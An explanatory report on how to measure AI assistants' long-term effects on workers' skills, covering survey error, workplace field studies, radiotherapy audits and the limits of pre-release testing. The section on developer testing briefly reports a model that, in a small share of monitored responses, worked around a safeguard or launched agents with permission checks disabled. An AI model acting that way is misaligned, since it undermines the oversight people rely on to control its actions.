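People's standards can also shift. A consultant who has spent a year reading polished AI drafts may rate her own writing lower than before, although it hasn't changed. Another may rate his higher because he thinks of the assisted drafts as his own. News coverage can affect the answers too. Someone who has read that AI makes people lazy may blame AI for an ordinary lapse.

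Such errors hide real changes as well as creating false ones. Suppose that 60% of people who have lost a skill say so, and that 20% of people who haven't also say so. If 10% of the workforce has lost the skill, the share reporting a loss is

0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 20% = 24%

Only a quarter of those reporting a loss have really had one. If the true share doubles to 20%, the reported share rises only slightly, to 28%, so a manager relying on the survey would underestimate how much the problem had grown.

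Self-reports are much better evidence about things people can observe, such as whether they used an assistant this week, which tasks they gave it and whether their employer encourages it. In the Danish survey, 97.7% of chatbot users said AI had not affected their earnings, which agrees with the pay records. Self-reports are also the only direct source on people's motives, confidence and enjoyment.

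Checking falls somewhere in between, because people can remember looking up a source but may not notice that they skimmed the rest. Lee and colleagues asked about actions that signal critical thinking because they considered the thinking itself hard for people to observe. Records of behavior can show some of what people miss. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed the messages of 1,819 scientists and found that they followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of requests, for example by asking it to clarify, check or revise something. They did so more often when the request required more expertise. The messages don't show whether a scientist then repeated a calculation by hand, but researchers could ask about that in a survey.

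### Questions, diaries and short tests

Panel surveys would be better if researchers asked about particular events. A general question such as "Do you check AI output carefully?" invites people to describe how they would like to work. It would be more useful to ask what they last used the assistant for, what they checked, how they checked it, and whether they changed anything. Researchers should also ask when people started using the assistant, which product they use now, and when they last did the same task without it. Keeping the wording identical in every round makes the answers comparable.

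Diaries reduce how much people have to remember. Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues (2024) had 21 young professionals keep one for two weeks in a study of how ChatGPT affected their sense of productivity and accomplishment. Panel members could keep a two-week diary every six months, answering a few questions at the end of each working day. Writing daily about what they checked might make people check more, so researchers should assign the diary to a random part of the panel and compare that group's later work with everyone else's.

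Survey questions and diaries can't replace a test of unaided performance. A study by Kares and colleagues shows that repeated tasks are practical on a small scale. Over 13 weeks, 18 psychology graduate students did writing and data-analysis tasks with and without ChatGPT while being trained to use AI. They worked faster with ChatGPT but processed the information less. Because the study had so few students and all of them were being trained, it can't show how months of use alone would change their unaided work.

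A large survey could include a 15-minute version of the test. Some respondents would do a short task from their own job without AI, while others would review saved AI output containing a few planted errors. Detecting the fall in error-catching in the earlier example would take about 111 people per group, so 1% of the Danish survey's respondents would have been enough. People who agree to be tested may be unusually confident, and the groups would still differ in more than their use of AI. But their first scores would provide the baseline that self-reports lack. Asking people to predict their scores beforehand would also show whether they had noticed any decline.

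Each round should also include some new people. Comparing their scores with those of similar returning members would show how much dropout and practice with the test had affected the results.

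## Long-term observation inside workplaces

Researchers who spend months in a workplace can notice changes that a survey would miss because nobody thought to ask about them, such as a specialist drafting fewer plans or an engineer sending prompts over lunch. They usually observe too few people to say how common such changes are or how much AI contributed to them.

### A year with an AI planning tool

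In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed radiation oncologists, dosimetrists and medical physicists through their first year with a commercial AI tool that drafts treatment plans for them to review and adjust. Oncologists direct the treatment, dosimetrists work out where the dose should go to destroy the tumor while sparing the healthy tissue around it, and medical physicists fine-tune the machines. The researchers call the tool RadPlan, a pseudonym, and don't name the hospital system, which has five sites in North America.

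The 42 participants were 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. Ehsan and colleagues logged the use of RadPlan and ran 52 think-aloud sessions, in which people described their reasoning as they worked. They also held 24 interviews and five workshops.

| Month | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | Planning is about 15% faster and plans are slightly better. A few people at the first workshop mention shortcuts. |
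| 3 | At the second workshop, people say their intuition is getting rusty. They comment on a proposed log of who changed each plan, when and why. |
| 5 or 6 | After several weeks with the log, people at the third workshop mark approvals that look too quick. |
| 8 | The fourth workshop discusses regular planning exercises without AI. |
| 9 | By now, at least three dosimetrists say they have become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. |
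| 11 | At the fifth workshop, people worry about the future of their profession. |

The most specific change was that one dosimetrist, who had normally drafted three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. She told an interviewer that she might be skipping some of her "usual tinkering". Plan quality stayed within acceptable limits, so managers saw only that the work was getting faster. One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

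People tended to trust RadPlan with simple tumors, but a senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even with complex cases.

A minority found ways to stay in practice. One participant planned at least one case a week without AI. An oncologist spent one session a week outlining organs on scans by hand, and recorded it as quality assurance. Another reviewed a case without the tool after making three instant approvals in a row. A physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee.

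If someone had kept the predictions from the bet, the team would have had a weekly record of the judgments people made before seeing the AI's answer. An independent expert could then have scored them, since a prediction can match RadPlan's output without being a good plan.

### How far to trust the hospital findings

The evidence for a loss of skill is mostly what people said about themselves. Three dosimetrists are a large share of the seven in the study, but the paper doesn't report how long each of them took to plan by hand before RadPlan arrived. Ehsan and colleagues asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI during a workshop and report that it took longer than it used to, but they give no times. The colonoscopy studies, whatever their faults, do include counts of what doctors found with the AI off.

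There was no control group either, and harder cases or a heavier workload could also make people feel slower. The interviews took place early, midway and late in the year, but the paper's table of participants marks 24 different people as interviewees, so each apparently gave only one interview. If the later interviews were gloomier, that could be partly because different people were speaking.

The research may have influenced what people said. Interviewers probed for signs such as quicker approvals. In one group discussion, participants described near misses they had never before connected with a loss of skill. They may have recognized a real pattern or reinterpreted ordinary mistakes after hearing colleagues worry.

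Staff also had a reason to stress the hospital's need for human experts, because they used the log to argue against a staff reduction. One oncologist said it showed 23 violations of dose limits in a month that the AI had missed and people had caught. If that count is right, people were still catching some of the AI's errors, but we can't tell whether their checking had got worse without knowing how many violations they missed.

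Ehsan and colleagues added the log to RadPlan halfway through the year because staff were worried about relying too much on the tool. Participants said the log helped them question the AI, but the most serious complaints came after it was added. The log may have been too weak to prevent the decline, or it may have drawn attention to quick approvals that people would otherwise have ignored. With five sites, the researchers could have introduced the log at a different time at each site and compared the results.

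Some of the labels on the quotations are also wrong. The table lists physicists P01 to P12, but the paper quotes a P13 and a P14. It presents P07 as an oncologist and P09 as a dosimetrist, although the table lists both as physicists. P09 made the most striking comment about the exercise without AI, about having "unlearned some optimizations". If P09 is a physicist, we don't know what a dosimetrist said after that exercise. These may be anonymization errors, but they make it harder to count how many people in each job reported a problem.

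The study is therefore fairly good evidence that some specialists considered fewer alternatives and approved plans faster, but much weaker evidence that they had lost the ability to plan.

Other radiotherapy staff have described AI more favorably. King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026) summarizes interviews with 32 professionals at five English centres who used AI to outline healthy organs on scans. They did not feel AI had taken over their expertise, and one oncologist said, "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps."

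The difference may lie in the task, since outlining organs can be tedious, while choosing between treatment plans is closer to what specialists value in their work. The English interviewees also said that their AI made basic mistakes, which reminded them to check it. A physicist at the North American hospitals complained that the new AI was so smooth that people stopped thinking. But people can lose a skill they don't value, and the English interviews didn't test whether that had happened.

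### Eight months at a technology company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them, according to ITPro. The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that the researchers were on site two days a week.

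In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye said the researchers had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces or increases work. She watched how people organized their days, attended meetings and joined everyday conversations. The researchers also held more than 40 interviews with people from different departments, asking them to describe their work step by step and say what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before.

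The researchers found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. Some did jobs that would previously have gone to a colleague or not been done at all. Employees sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several tasks going at once, for example by leaving an AI agent running while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

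One person's use of AI could create work for another. Ranganathan and Ye report that engineers spent more time correcting AI-assisted code from colleagues in other roles and finishing changes those colleagues had left unfinished. This could distort a trial that randomly assigns an assistant to individuals. If engineers in the control group had to correct code from colleagues who had the assistant, their own work would slow down, and the assistant would look more useful than it was.

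People also described AI differently depending on the period they were talking about. When they discussed prompting and experimenting, they spoke of momentum and new abilities. Looking back over their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Ratings collected straight after each task could therefore capture the enthusiasm but miss the strain, so it would make sense to add questions about the whole week to a work diary.

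Ranganathan and Ye's study has no comparison company, so its findings could partly reflect a busy year or the arrival of better coding agents. Employees may not all have chosen freely to do more, even though there was no mandate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* that employees felt implicit pressure when they saw colleagues producing more with AI, and notes that the research was still in progress. Ye's warning that constant switching can impair judgment and increase errors is plausible, but it is a prediction about the pattern's eventual effects.

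The sample is also smaller than the 200 employees Willison (2026) reports in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work*, since 200 is roughly the size of the whole company. Willison finds the same pattern in his own programming, where an hour or two of running projects in parallel can use up most of his mental energy for the day.

In the Microsoft Copilot trial, by contrast, license holders worked slightly less outside their regular hours. Both results could be right, since an assistant that summarizes email may reduce evening work and an agent that can start a new project from one prompt may add to it.

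### What observers can see, and what people hide

The planning tool and the technology company show why it helps to observe work before deciding what to measure. A researcher measuring time savings would have asked how long each task took. Employees could have accurately answered that tasks were faster, and the researcher would have missed that they were doing more of them. Observers can also find out what a recorded action means. A log can show that a dosimetrist approved a plan in ten seconds, but in a think-aloud session she might explain that she had checked the two organs that mattered.

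Even researchers who observe a workplace in person can miss much of the AI use there, because people may hide it. Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, note that workers often adopt these tools without their managers' approval and may play down their use for fear of seeming lazy or incompetent. The researchers therefore met participants away from the workplace. Over seven months, eight master's students who also did internships or other professional work brought in more than 600 conversations with AI and discussed them as a group.

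Alcaras and Ricci found that prompting, evaluating and correcting added many small tasks that disrupted existing routines. A researcher who timed only the main task could miss this extra work. The students were paid, received professional AI accounts and did exercises that made them examine their own habits. These conditions encouraged openness but may also have changed how the students used AI.

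### From an observation to an indicator

An observation becomes more useful when researchers can measure the same behavior in many people over time. To follow up on the dosimetrist who drafted fewer plans, a hospital could count the alternatives that staff create before approving each plan, starting several months before it introduces the AI. It would have to decide what qualifies as an alternative, since moving one beam slightly is not the same as trying a different approach.

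The hospital would also have to compare similar cases. Suppose a dosimetrist drafts four plans for a complex case and two for a routine one. If complex cases fall from half of her work to a quarter, her average falls from 3 plans per case to 2.5, although her habits haven't changed. The hospital should therefore report routine and complex cases separately, and compare sites that have the tool with sites still waiting for it.

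People can sensibly consider fewer alternatives when the first draft is better. Researchers could test whether the number of alternatives people consider is related to their judgment by giving staff saved cases in which the AI's plan has a known weakness. If those who consider fewer alternatives miss the weakness more often, the count is a useful warning sign. Ehsan and colleagues propose other signs, including instant approvals, missing explanations and, in programming, AI-written code that people merge without editing. They did not test whether any of these predicts a loss of skill.

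A London radiotherapy department has tracked a similar indicator, the share of AI-drawn organ outlines that staff leave unedited. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025) compared the software's outlines with the versions that staff finally approved, in an audit covering 1,255 patients over 18 months and about 40 members of staff. The unedited share rose from 21.5% to 40%. Some of the rise came from changes to the software and to local practice, but when the three structures most affected by those changes were excluded, the share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

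Most of the change came after the first two months. Staff said they had stopped making edits that wouldn't affect treatment, and that the department's own practice had moved closer to the guidelines the AI followed. Mason and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was automation bias or a conscious decision, and suspected a combination.

A second measurement in the audit gives some support to the staff's account. It shows how much of the AI's outline lies within 3 millimetres of the approved one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Excluding the three affected structures, the average hardly changed over the 18 months, which suggests that people had mostly stopped making small edits. However, an average can hide rare but serious errors. If one outline in 100 had scored 0.5 and staff stopped correcting it, the average would rise by only 0.005.

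*ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, suggests tracking both how closely approved outlines match the AI's and how long people spend adjusting them. If the match gets closer while the AI model stays the same and people spend less time on adjustments, automation bias could be the reason. The same pattern would appear if people had simply learned which edits don't matter. A department could distinguish between these explanations by inserting a few faulty outlines into a test set and checking whether staff still correct the important errors.

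Intensified work is easier to count, but the results are also easy to misread. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports an analysis by ActivTrak, which sells workplace monitoring software. The analysis covered 9,140 people at 467 companies from April to September 2026.

| Measure | AI users | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workday | 8.4 to 9.1 hours | 7.6 hours (non-users) |
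| Switches between programs per hour | 1.1 (heavy users) | 0.95 (non-users) |
| Average stretch of uninterrupted work | 37.8 minutes (heavy users) | 48.2 minutes (light users) |

These differences match what Ranganathan and Ye observed, but don't establish that AI caused them. ActivTrak defined heavy users as people who spent more than 45 minutes a day on AI tools, in at least five sessions. People who work longer days have more opportunity to reach that threshold, so heavy users would tend to have longer days even if AI had no effect. Opening a separate AI program also counts as a switch, and people whose AI was built into their main program switched only 0.6 times an hour. The workday figures measure spans of time, including inactive periods, so one prompt in the evening could make a day look much longer.

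A better test would follow the same people from before they had AI, alongside colleagues still waiting for it. It could measure the changes the observers noticed, such as prompts sent during lunch, tasks outside a person's usual role, and time spent correcting other people's AI-assisted work.

People may change their behavior once they know someone is counting. A dosimetrist whose manager expects three alternatives can add two poor ones in a minute, and a programmer can avoid a warning about unedited code by renaming a variable. Ehsan and colleagues reduced this risk by letting only clinicians see their log, offering to hide names, and keeping the log separate from performance data. A hospital that wants honest counts of quick approvals would need similar protections in place before it starts counting.

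## What testing before release can and cannot show

A hospital can count quick approvals only once its staff have the tool. AI developers test a model before customers get it and publish many of the results in a system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and safety. If these tests could reveal that an assistant will weaken people's skills or make them check its work less carefully, the developer could change the assistant before anyone had used it for months.

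### What developers test

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety tests into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For a coding agent, a capability test might measure how often its code works, an interaction test might check whether programmers notice when it doesn't, and a systemic test might check whether firms still train junior programmers. Interaction tests include short trials with people, such as comparing how well programmers perform with an AI system and with a human partner. When Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the tests available in October 2023, most measured capability.

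Developers now test longer conversations and tasks, but they still mostly measure the model rather than its effects on users. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, covers tests of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agent safety, alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), model welfare, and capabilities. Anthropic also monitored the model while its staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model worked around a safeguard or started other agents with permission checks disabled.

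None of the card's more than 150 headings names a test that follows users over time. The next version, Claude Fable 5.2, has its own card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that card by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), covers much the same topics, from biological threats to attacks on agents.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has similar priorities. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra emphasizes protection against cyberattacks, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and monitoring. According to the system card, OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever customers have it use tools. This monitoring can catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it isn't designed to detect a user who has stopped reading the agent's work.

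In 2025, OpenAI added a test for "emotional reliance", a harm that builds up gradually. In the test, a language model grades ChatGPT's replies against the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI used it to compare an August version of ChatGPT's default model with an October one. A better score means that fewer replies broke the rules, but it doesn't establish that users became less dependent.

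Other developers also seem to pay little attention to gradual effects. Chalkidis and Søgaard did a keyword search of technical documents from 2022 to 2025 on seven model families, including Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and found that the documents rarely covered deskilling or addiction. The search could have missed tests described in other words, so the result is only a rough guide. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for this, including weak commercial incentives and the difficulty of identifying such harms early. Unlike an insult, which a grader can find in a single reply, a user's loss of skill doesn't show up in a transcript.

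### Five days with a chatbot

A five-day study of 992 people by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gives an idea of what a longer test before release could detect. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One had no personal information, another received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a survey. Each day, participants discussed a set topic for 15 to 20 minutes and then rated the experience.

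| Rating | Average change per session | Implied change from day 1 to day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| The chatbot's competence | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| The chatbot's usefulness | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Willingness to follow its advice | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Appropriateness of its replies | about 0 | about 0 |

The first five ratings rose in every group. The changes were modest, since closeness averaged about 4.2 points, but a test with one session would have missed them. Ratings of appropriateness stayed level, which makes it less likely that people rated everything higher as they got used to the questionnaire.

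The order of the topics may explain part of the trend. The first topic was an ideal relationship, and the third was boundaries with a particular person in the participant's life. If everyone took the topics in that order, conversations may have become more intimate because the later topics were more personal. Shuffling the topics would remove this problem.

Stopping after one day would also have given a misleading picture of personalization. On the first day, people using either personalized chatbot were less willing to follow its advice than people using the ordinary one. For the chatbot with a survey profile, the gap was 0.39 points, and it roughly halved by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may at first dislike a chatbot that seems to know them. But users of the chatbot with memory were also less willing to follow advice on the first day, when it had nothing to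 remember. The paper acknowledges that the personalized chatbots' different instructions may have caused the gap.

After five days, users of the ordinary chatbot and of the one with memory had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Users of the chatbot with a survey profile did not show the same decline. Grading the chatbots' replies could not have revealed this difference.

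The study is less informative about judgment. After the last session, participants reviewed the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of which were impossible. Personalization made no detectable difference to how many impossible suggestions they accepted. But nobody did this task on the first day, so the result doesn't show whether people became more or less critical during the week.

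### Gaps that more effort could close

Much of what the five-day study lacked would have been cheap to add. Participants earned $20 an hour, and a typical session or intake survey took 26 minutes. Payments to participants, including a $4 bonus, came to roughly $60,000. Giving 1,000 people a half-hour test at the start and another at the end would have added $20,000. A comparison group of 330 people who filled in the same questionnaires without a chatbot would have cost less than $20,000.

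Testing more representative users would cost more. Half of the participants were 32 or younger, and all came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. A developer that sells to law firms should test lawyers. The earlier error-catching example needed 222 people (111 per group), and giving each of them two one-hour tests would cost $66,600 at the $150 an hour that METR first paid the software developers it studied.

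Developers can also test the model in long conversations, which could reveal two patterns that single-prompt tests miss. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes both. Some behavior is harmless once but harmful when repeated. An assistant that offers to write the next function is being helpful, but if it does so after every step, a trainee may never write one. Other behavior appears only after several turns, as when an assistant gives hints at first but supplies answers when the user keeps asking.

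Researchers can easily run such tests thousands of times with simulated users, for example by instructing one AI model to act as an impatient trainee and talk to the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues see this as a way to study harms without exposing people to them, but warn that simulations may be unrealistic and can understate differences between groups of people. In September, a version of Anthropic's model without safeguards scored in a worrying range on a test of running influence campaigns, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

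Skill loss poses a more basic problem because a simulated trainee has no skill to lose unless the researcher programs a rate of loss, as Di Santi and Florida did.

A developer could pay for many more sessions. At the five-day study's rates, one a week for six months would cost about $225 per person, or $225,000 for 1,000 people. The six months needed to run the study would be a bigger problem than the cost.

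### Gaps that remain

Adding participants to a short test can't make up for its length. Testing 26,000 people for a week gives a precise estimate of effects in the first week but no information about effects in the twenty-sixth. Extrapolating from early results is risky because effects can level off or reverse. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 1980 persuasion experiment in which repeating a message made it more convincing only up to a point.

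A developer could hold each model back for six months to test it, but this would be a drastic change from current practice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. A company willing to wait would still have to decide what people should use in the meantime. If participants already use the previous model every day, the trial measures the effect of switching models and does not capture skill they have already lost.

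At work, people also choose which tasks to give an assistant and which settings to use, and their choices may change with experience, as the rise in auto-approval among Claude Code users suggests. In the five-day study, the researchers chose the topics and the chatbot kept to them. A trial can let people make these choices, but its results then depend on the jobs and products in the trial. Anthropic found that safety instructions on its own website improved how the model handled harmful requests, but other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, and Anthropic can't test every combination in advance.

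Workplaces reorganize around a tool only after many people have it. A firm that lends an assistant to 20 employees for a trial trains its junior staff as before. If everyone gets one, the firm may hire fewer junior staff, give reviewers more cases or drop a second check. Weidinger and colleagues note that people may also trust a system more when their friends and colleagues use it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that controlled studies can miss such changes in institutions and professional practice, even when they measure effects on individuals well.

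Finally, the product changes during the study. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic released models only a little less often. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, less than six weeks before the one for Fable 5.1. Not every customer switches each time, but many would switch during a six-month study.

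An update can change habits even if the model's answers stay the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that costs less and responds up to 30% faster than its predecessor. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for about twice as many hints when the penalty for each hint was lower. Faster and cheaper help may likewise lead people to give the assistant small tasks they used to do themselves.

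Researchers can keep participants on one version of the assistant or let them receive updates. Keeping one version shows which version caused any effect, but few customers may still be using it by the end of the study. If participants receive updates, researchers estimate the effect of having a current assistant for six months. That estimate is usually more useful to an employer, although it can't be attributed to any one model.

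Results from earlier models are still some evidence about new ones. If three versions had the same effect on lawyers' ability to review contracts, it would be reasonable to expect a similar effect from the fourth. The inference becomes weak when the new version can do something the earlier ones couldn't. If only the new version can negotiate for lawyers, no earlier study will have measured how delegating negotiation affects their own ability to do it.

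### Whether early proxies are enough

Developers may not need to wait months to see how an assistant changes the way people work if something they can measure before release predicts the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues propose experiments with people to find out which model behaviors affect users. Once researchers know this, they can test new models for those behaviors alone, quickly and cheaply.

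One obvious thing to test before release is whether an assistant teaches or only gives answers. A tester could pose as a learner, ask for the solution, and record whether the assistant supplies it, gives a hint or first asks for an attempt. The tester would then insist on the solution, since many users will. The Turkish school experiment supports this kind of test, because it would have distinguished GPT Base from GPT Tutor, and students who practised with GPT Base did worse on the exam.

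An imperfect proxy for long-term effects can still be useful. If an assistant prevents people from learning in a single session, a developer has reason to redesign it without waiting six months to measure the damage. It is much harder to conclude from a good score that months of use will be safe.

The main weakness of a teach-or-answer test is that it measures only the assistant's behavior. Shen and Tamkin's programmers all had the same assistant, yet average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 86% across patterns of use. Contractor and Reyes found that students learned more with an ordinary chatbot. Ru makes a related theoretical argument that people with equally good results may have delegated different parts of the thinking, such as polishing the language or forming the main argument, and may fare differently later. The assistant's style may also matter less for professionals. A lawyer with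 a deadline wants an answer and may switch assistants if hers keeps asking guiding questions.

Short trials with people include the user's side, but they can rank assistants in the wrong order. Recall that a daily loss of e points, of which a share r carries over to the next day, eventually levels off at e / (1 − r). Imagine two assistants:

- The first costs 1 point a day, and half of the loss carries over, so the loss levels off at 1 / 0.5 = 2 points.
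- The second costs 0.5 points a day, and 90% carries over, so the loss levels off at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 points.

A one-day trial would favor the second assistant, even though it does more damage in the long run. This could happen if the second assistant were so convenient that people also used it for the small tasks that would otherwise have restored their skill. The losses that Liu and colleagues found after ten minutes of help are therefore a reason to investigate further, but they don't show which product is worse over a year.

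To validate a proxy, researchers would have to score several assistants on it, randomly assign people to those assistants for months, and then test everyone without AI. The proxy works if the assistants with worse scores cause larger losses. Two assistants aren't enough, because a worthless proxy has a 50% chance of putting them in the right order. Four assistants can be ordered in 24 ways, so a worthless proxy has only about a 4% chance of ranking them all correctly.

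The groups would also have to be large, because the difference between using one assistant and another is probably smaller than the difference between using an assistant and using none. By the formula used earlier, detecting a 3-point difference (77% of errors caught instead of 80%) takes about 430 people per group, or about 1,700 for four assistants. The researchers would have to repeat the exercise for different kinds of work, since a proxy that predicts how well students learn algebra may not predict how well radiologists keep searching a scan.

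Even a validated proxy can stop predicting long-term effects once developers train assistants to score well on it. For example, a company could train its assistant to ask one guiding question before giving the answer. The assistant would score better, but users would learn to reply "just tell me" and practise no more than before. Researchers would therefore have to validate the proxy again with newer models, which requires studies after release.

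### What could run after release

After a product is released, researchers can observe people doing their own work for as long as those people use it. The researchers still need a comparison group, which the developer or employer is usually best placed to create.

A developer can keep a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get a new feature for some time. Google's advertising researchers did much the same with versions of the search page. An AI company could leave auto mode off by default for some customers and compare how well both groups later find planted errors. Because both groups use the assistant, this would measure only the effect of auto mode and would miss any loss of skill that the assistant caused equally in both.

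Before assigning people to groups, the company should recruit those who agree to be tested. If it asked for volunteers only at the end, people who felt their skills had slipped might refuse, and there could be more of them in one group. Starting with about 540 people per group would be enough to detect a 3-point difference even if 20% dropped out, so the company could release the feature to everyone else on schedule.

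Measuring the effect of the whole assistant requires a comparison group without it, which only an employer can realistically arrange. An employer could create one temporarily by staging the rollout, but few could do this today for general chatbots, because many programmers already refuse to work without AI. A staged rollout is more feasible for a specialized tool that people can't get elsewhere, such as RadPlan. To learn about six months of use, a hospital would have to make some departments wait six months for the tool, which would delay any benefit to their patients.

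A panel of consenting users, with usage records linked to tests, would cost less and could include people who have already used assistants for years. It would provide weaker evidence of cause, though. Researchers should record which version each person had on each day to check whether a change in scores followed an update. Ibrahim and colleagues note that most research platforms support only single sessions, and call for secure systems that can track people for longer.

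All three designs need scheduled tests in which staff work without AI. An hour every six months is a small part of a working year, but employers have to pay for it and cover the staff's absence. For dangerous work, staff should do the tests on saved cases or in a simulator, so that no patient or passenger is put at risk.

Withholding a feature is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether it helps or harms people over time. A holdout group should still receive security fixes, because withholding those would be wrong. Accepting a product's terms of service is poor consent to a test of one's professional competence, especially if an employer might see the score. Akbulut and colleagues had an ethics board review their study, explained its purpose to participants afterwards, and let them have their data deleted. A workplace study would need those protections and a guarantee that managers see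 only group averages.

Researchers also have to decide what to do if they see harm before the study ends. Checking the results every month makes a false alarm more likely. If six monthly checks were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The real figure is lower because each check includes data from earlier ones, but the researchers should still set a stricter threshold for stopping early. If a doctor's score is dangerously low, it would be hard to justify hiding it from her to avoid affecting the results. Retraining her would reduce the measured loss of skill, so the researchers should report how often they retrained participants.

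Developers could publish the results in the system card of the next model. Outsiders already read these documents closely. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that little is known about how companies and governments use evaluation results in their decisions. Before the study starts, a company could commit to acting on the results, for example by promising to turn auto mode off by default if the holdout group catches at least 3 percentage points more errors after six months.
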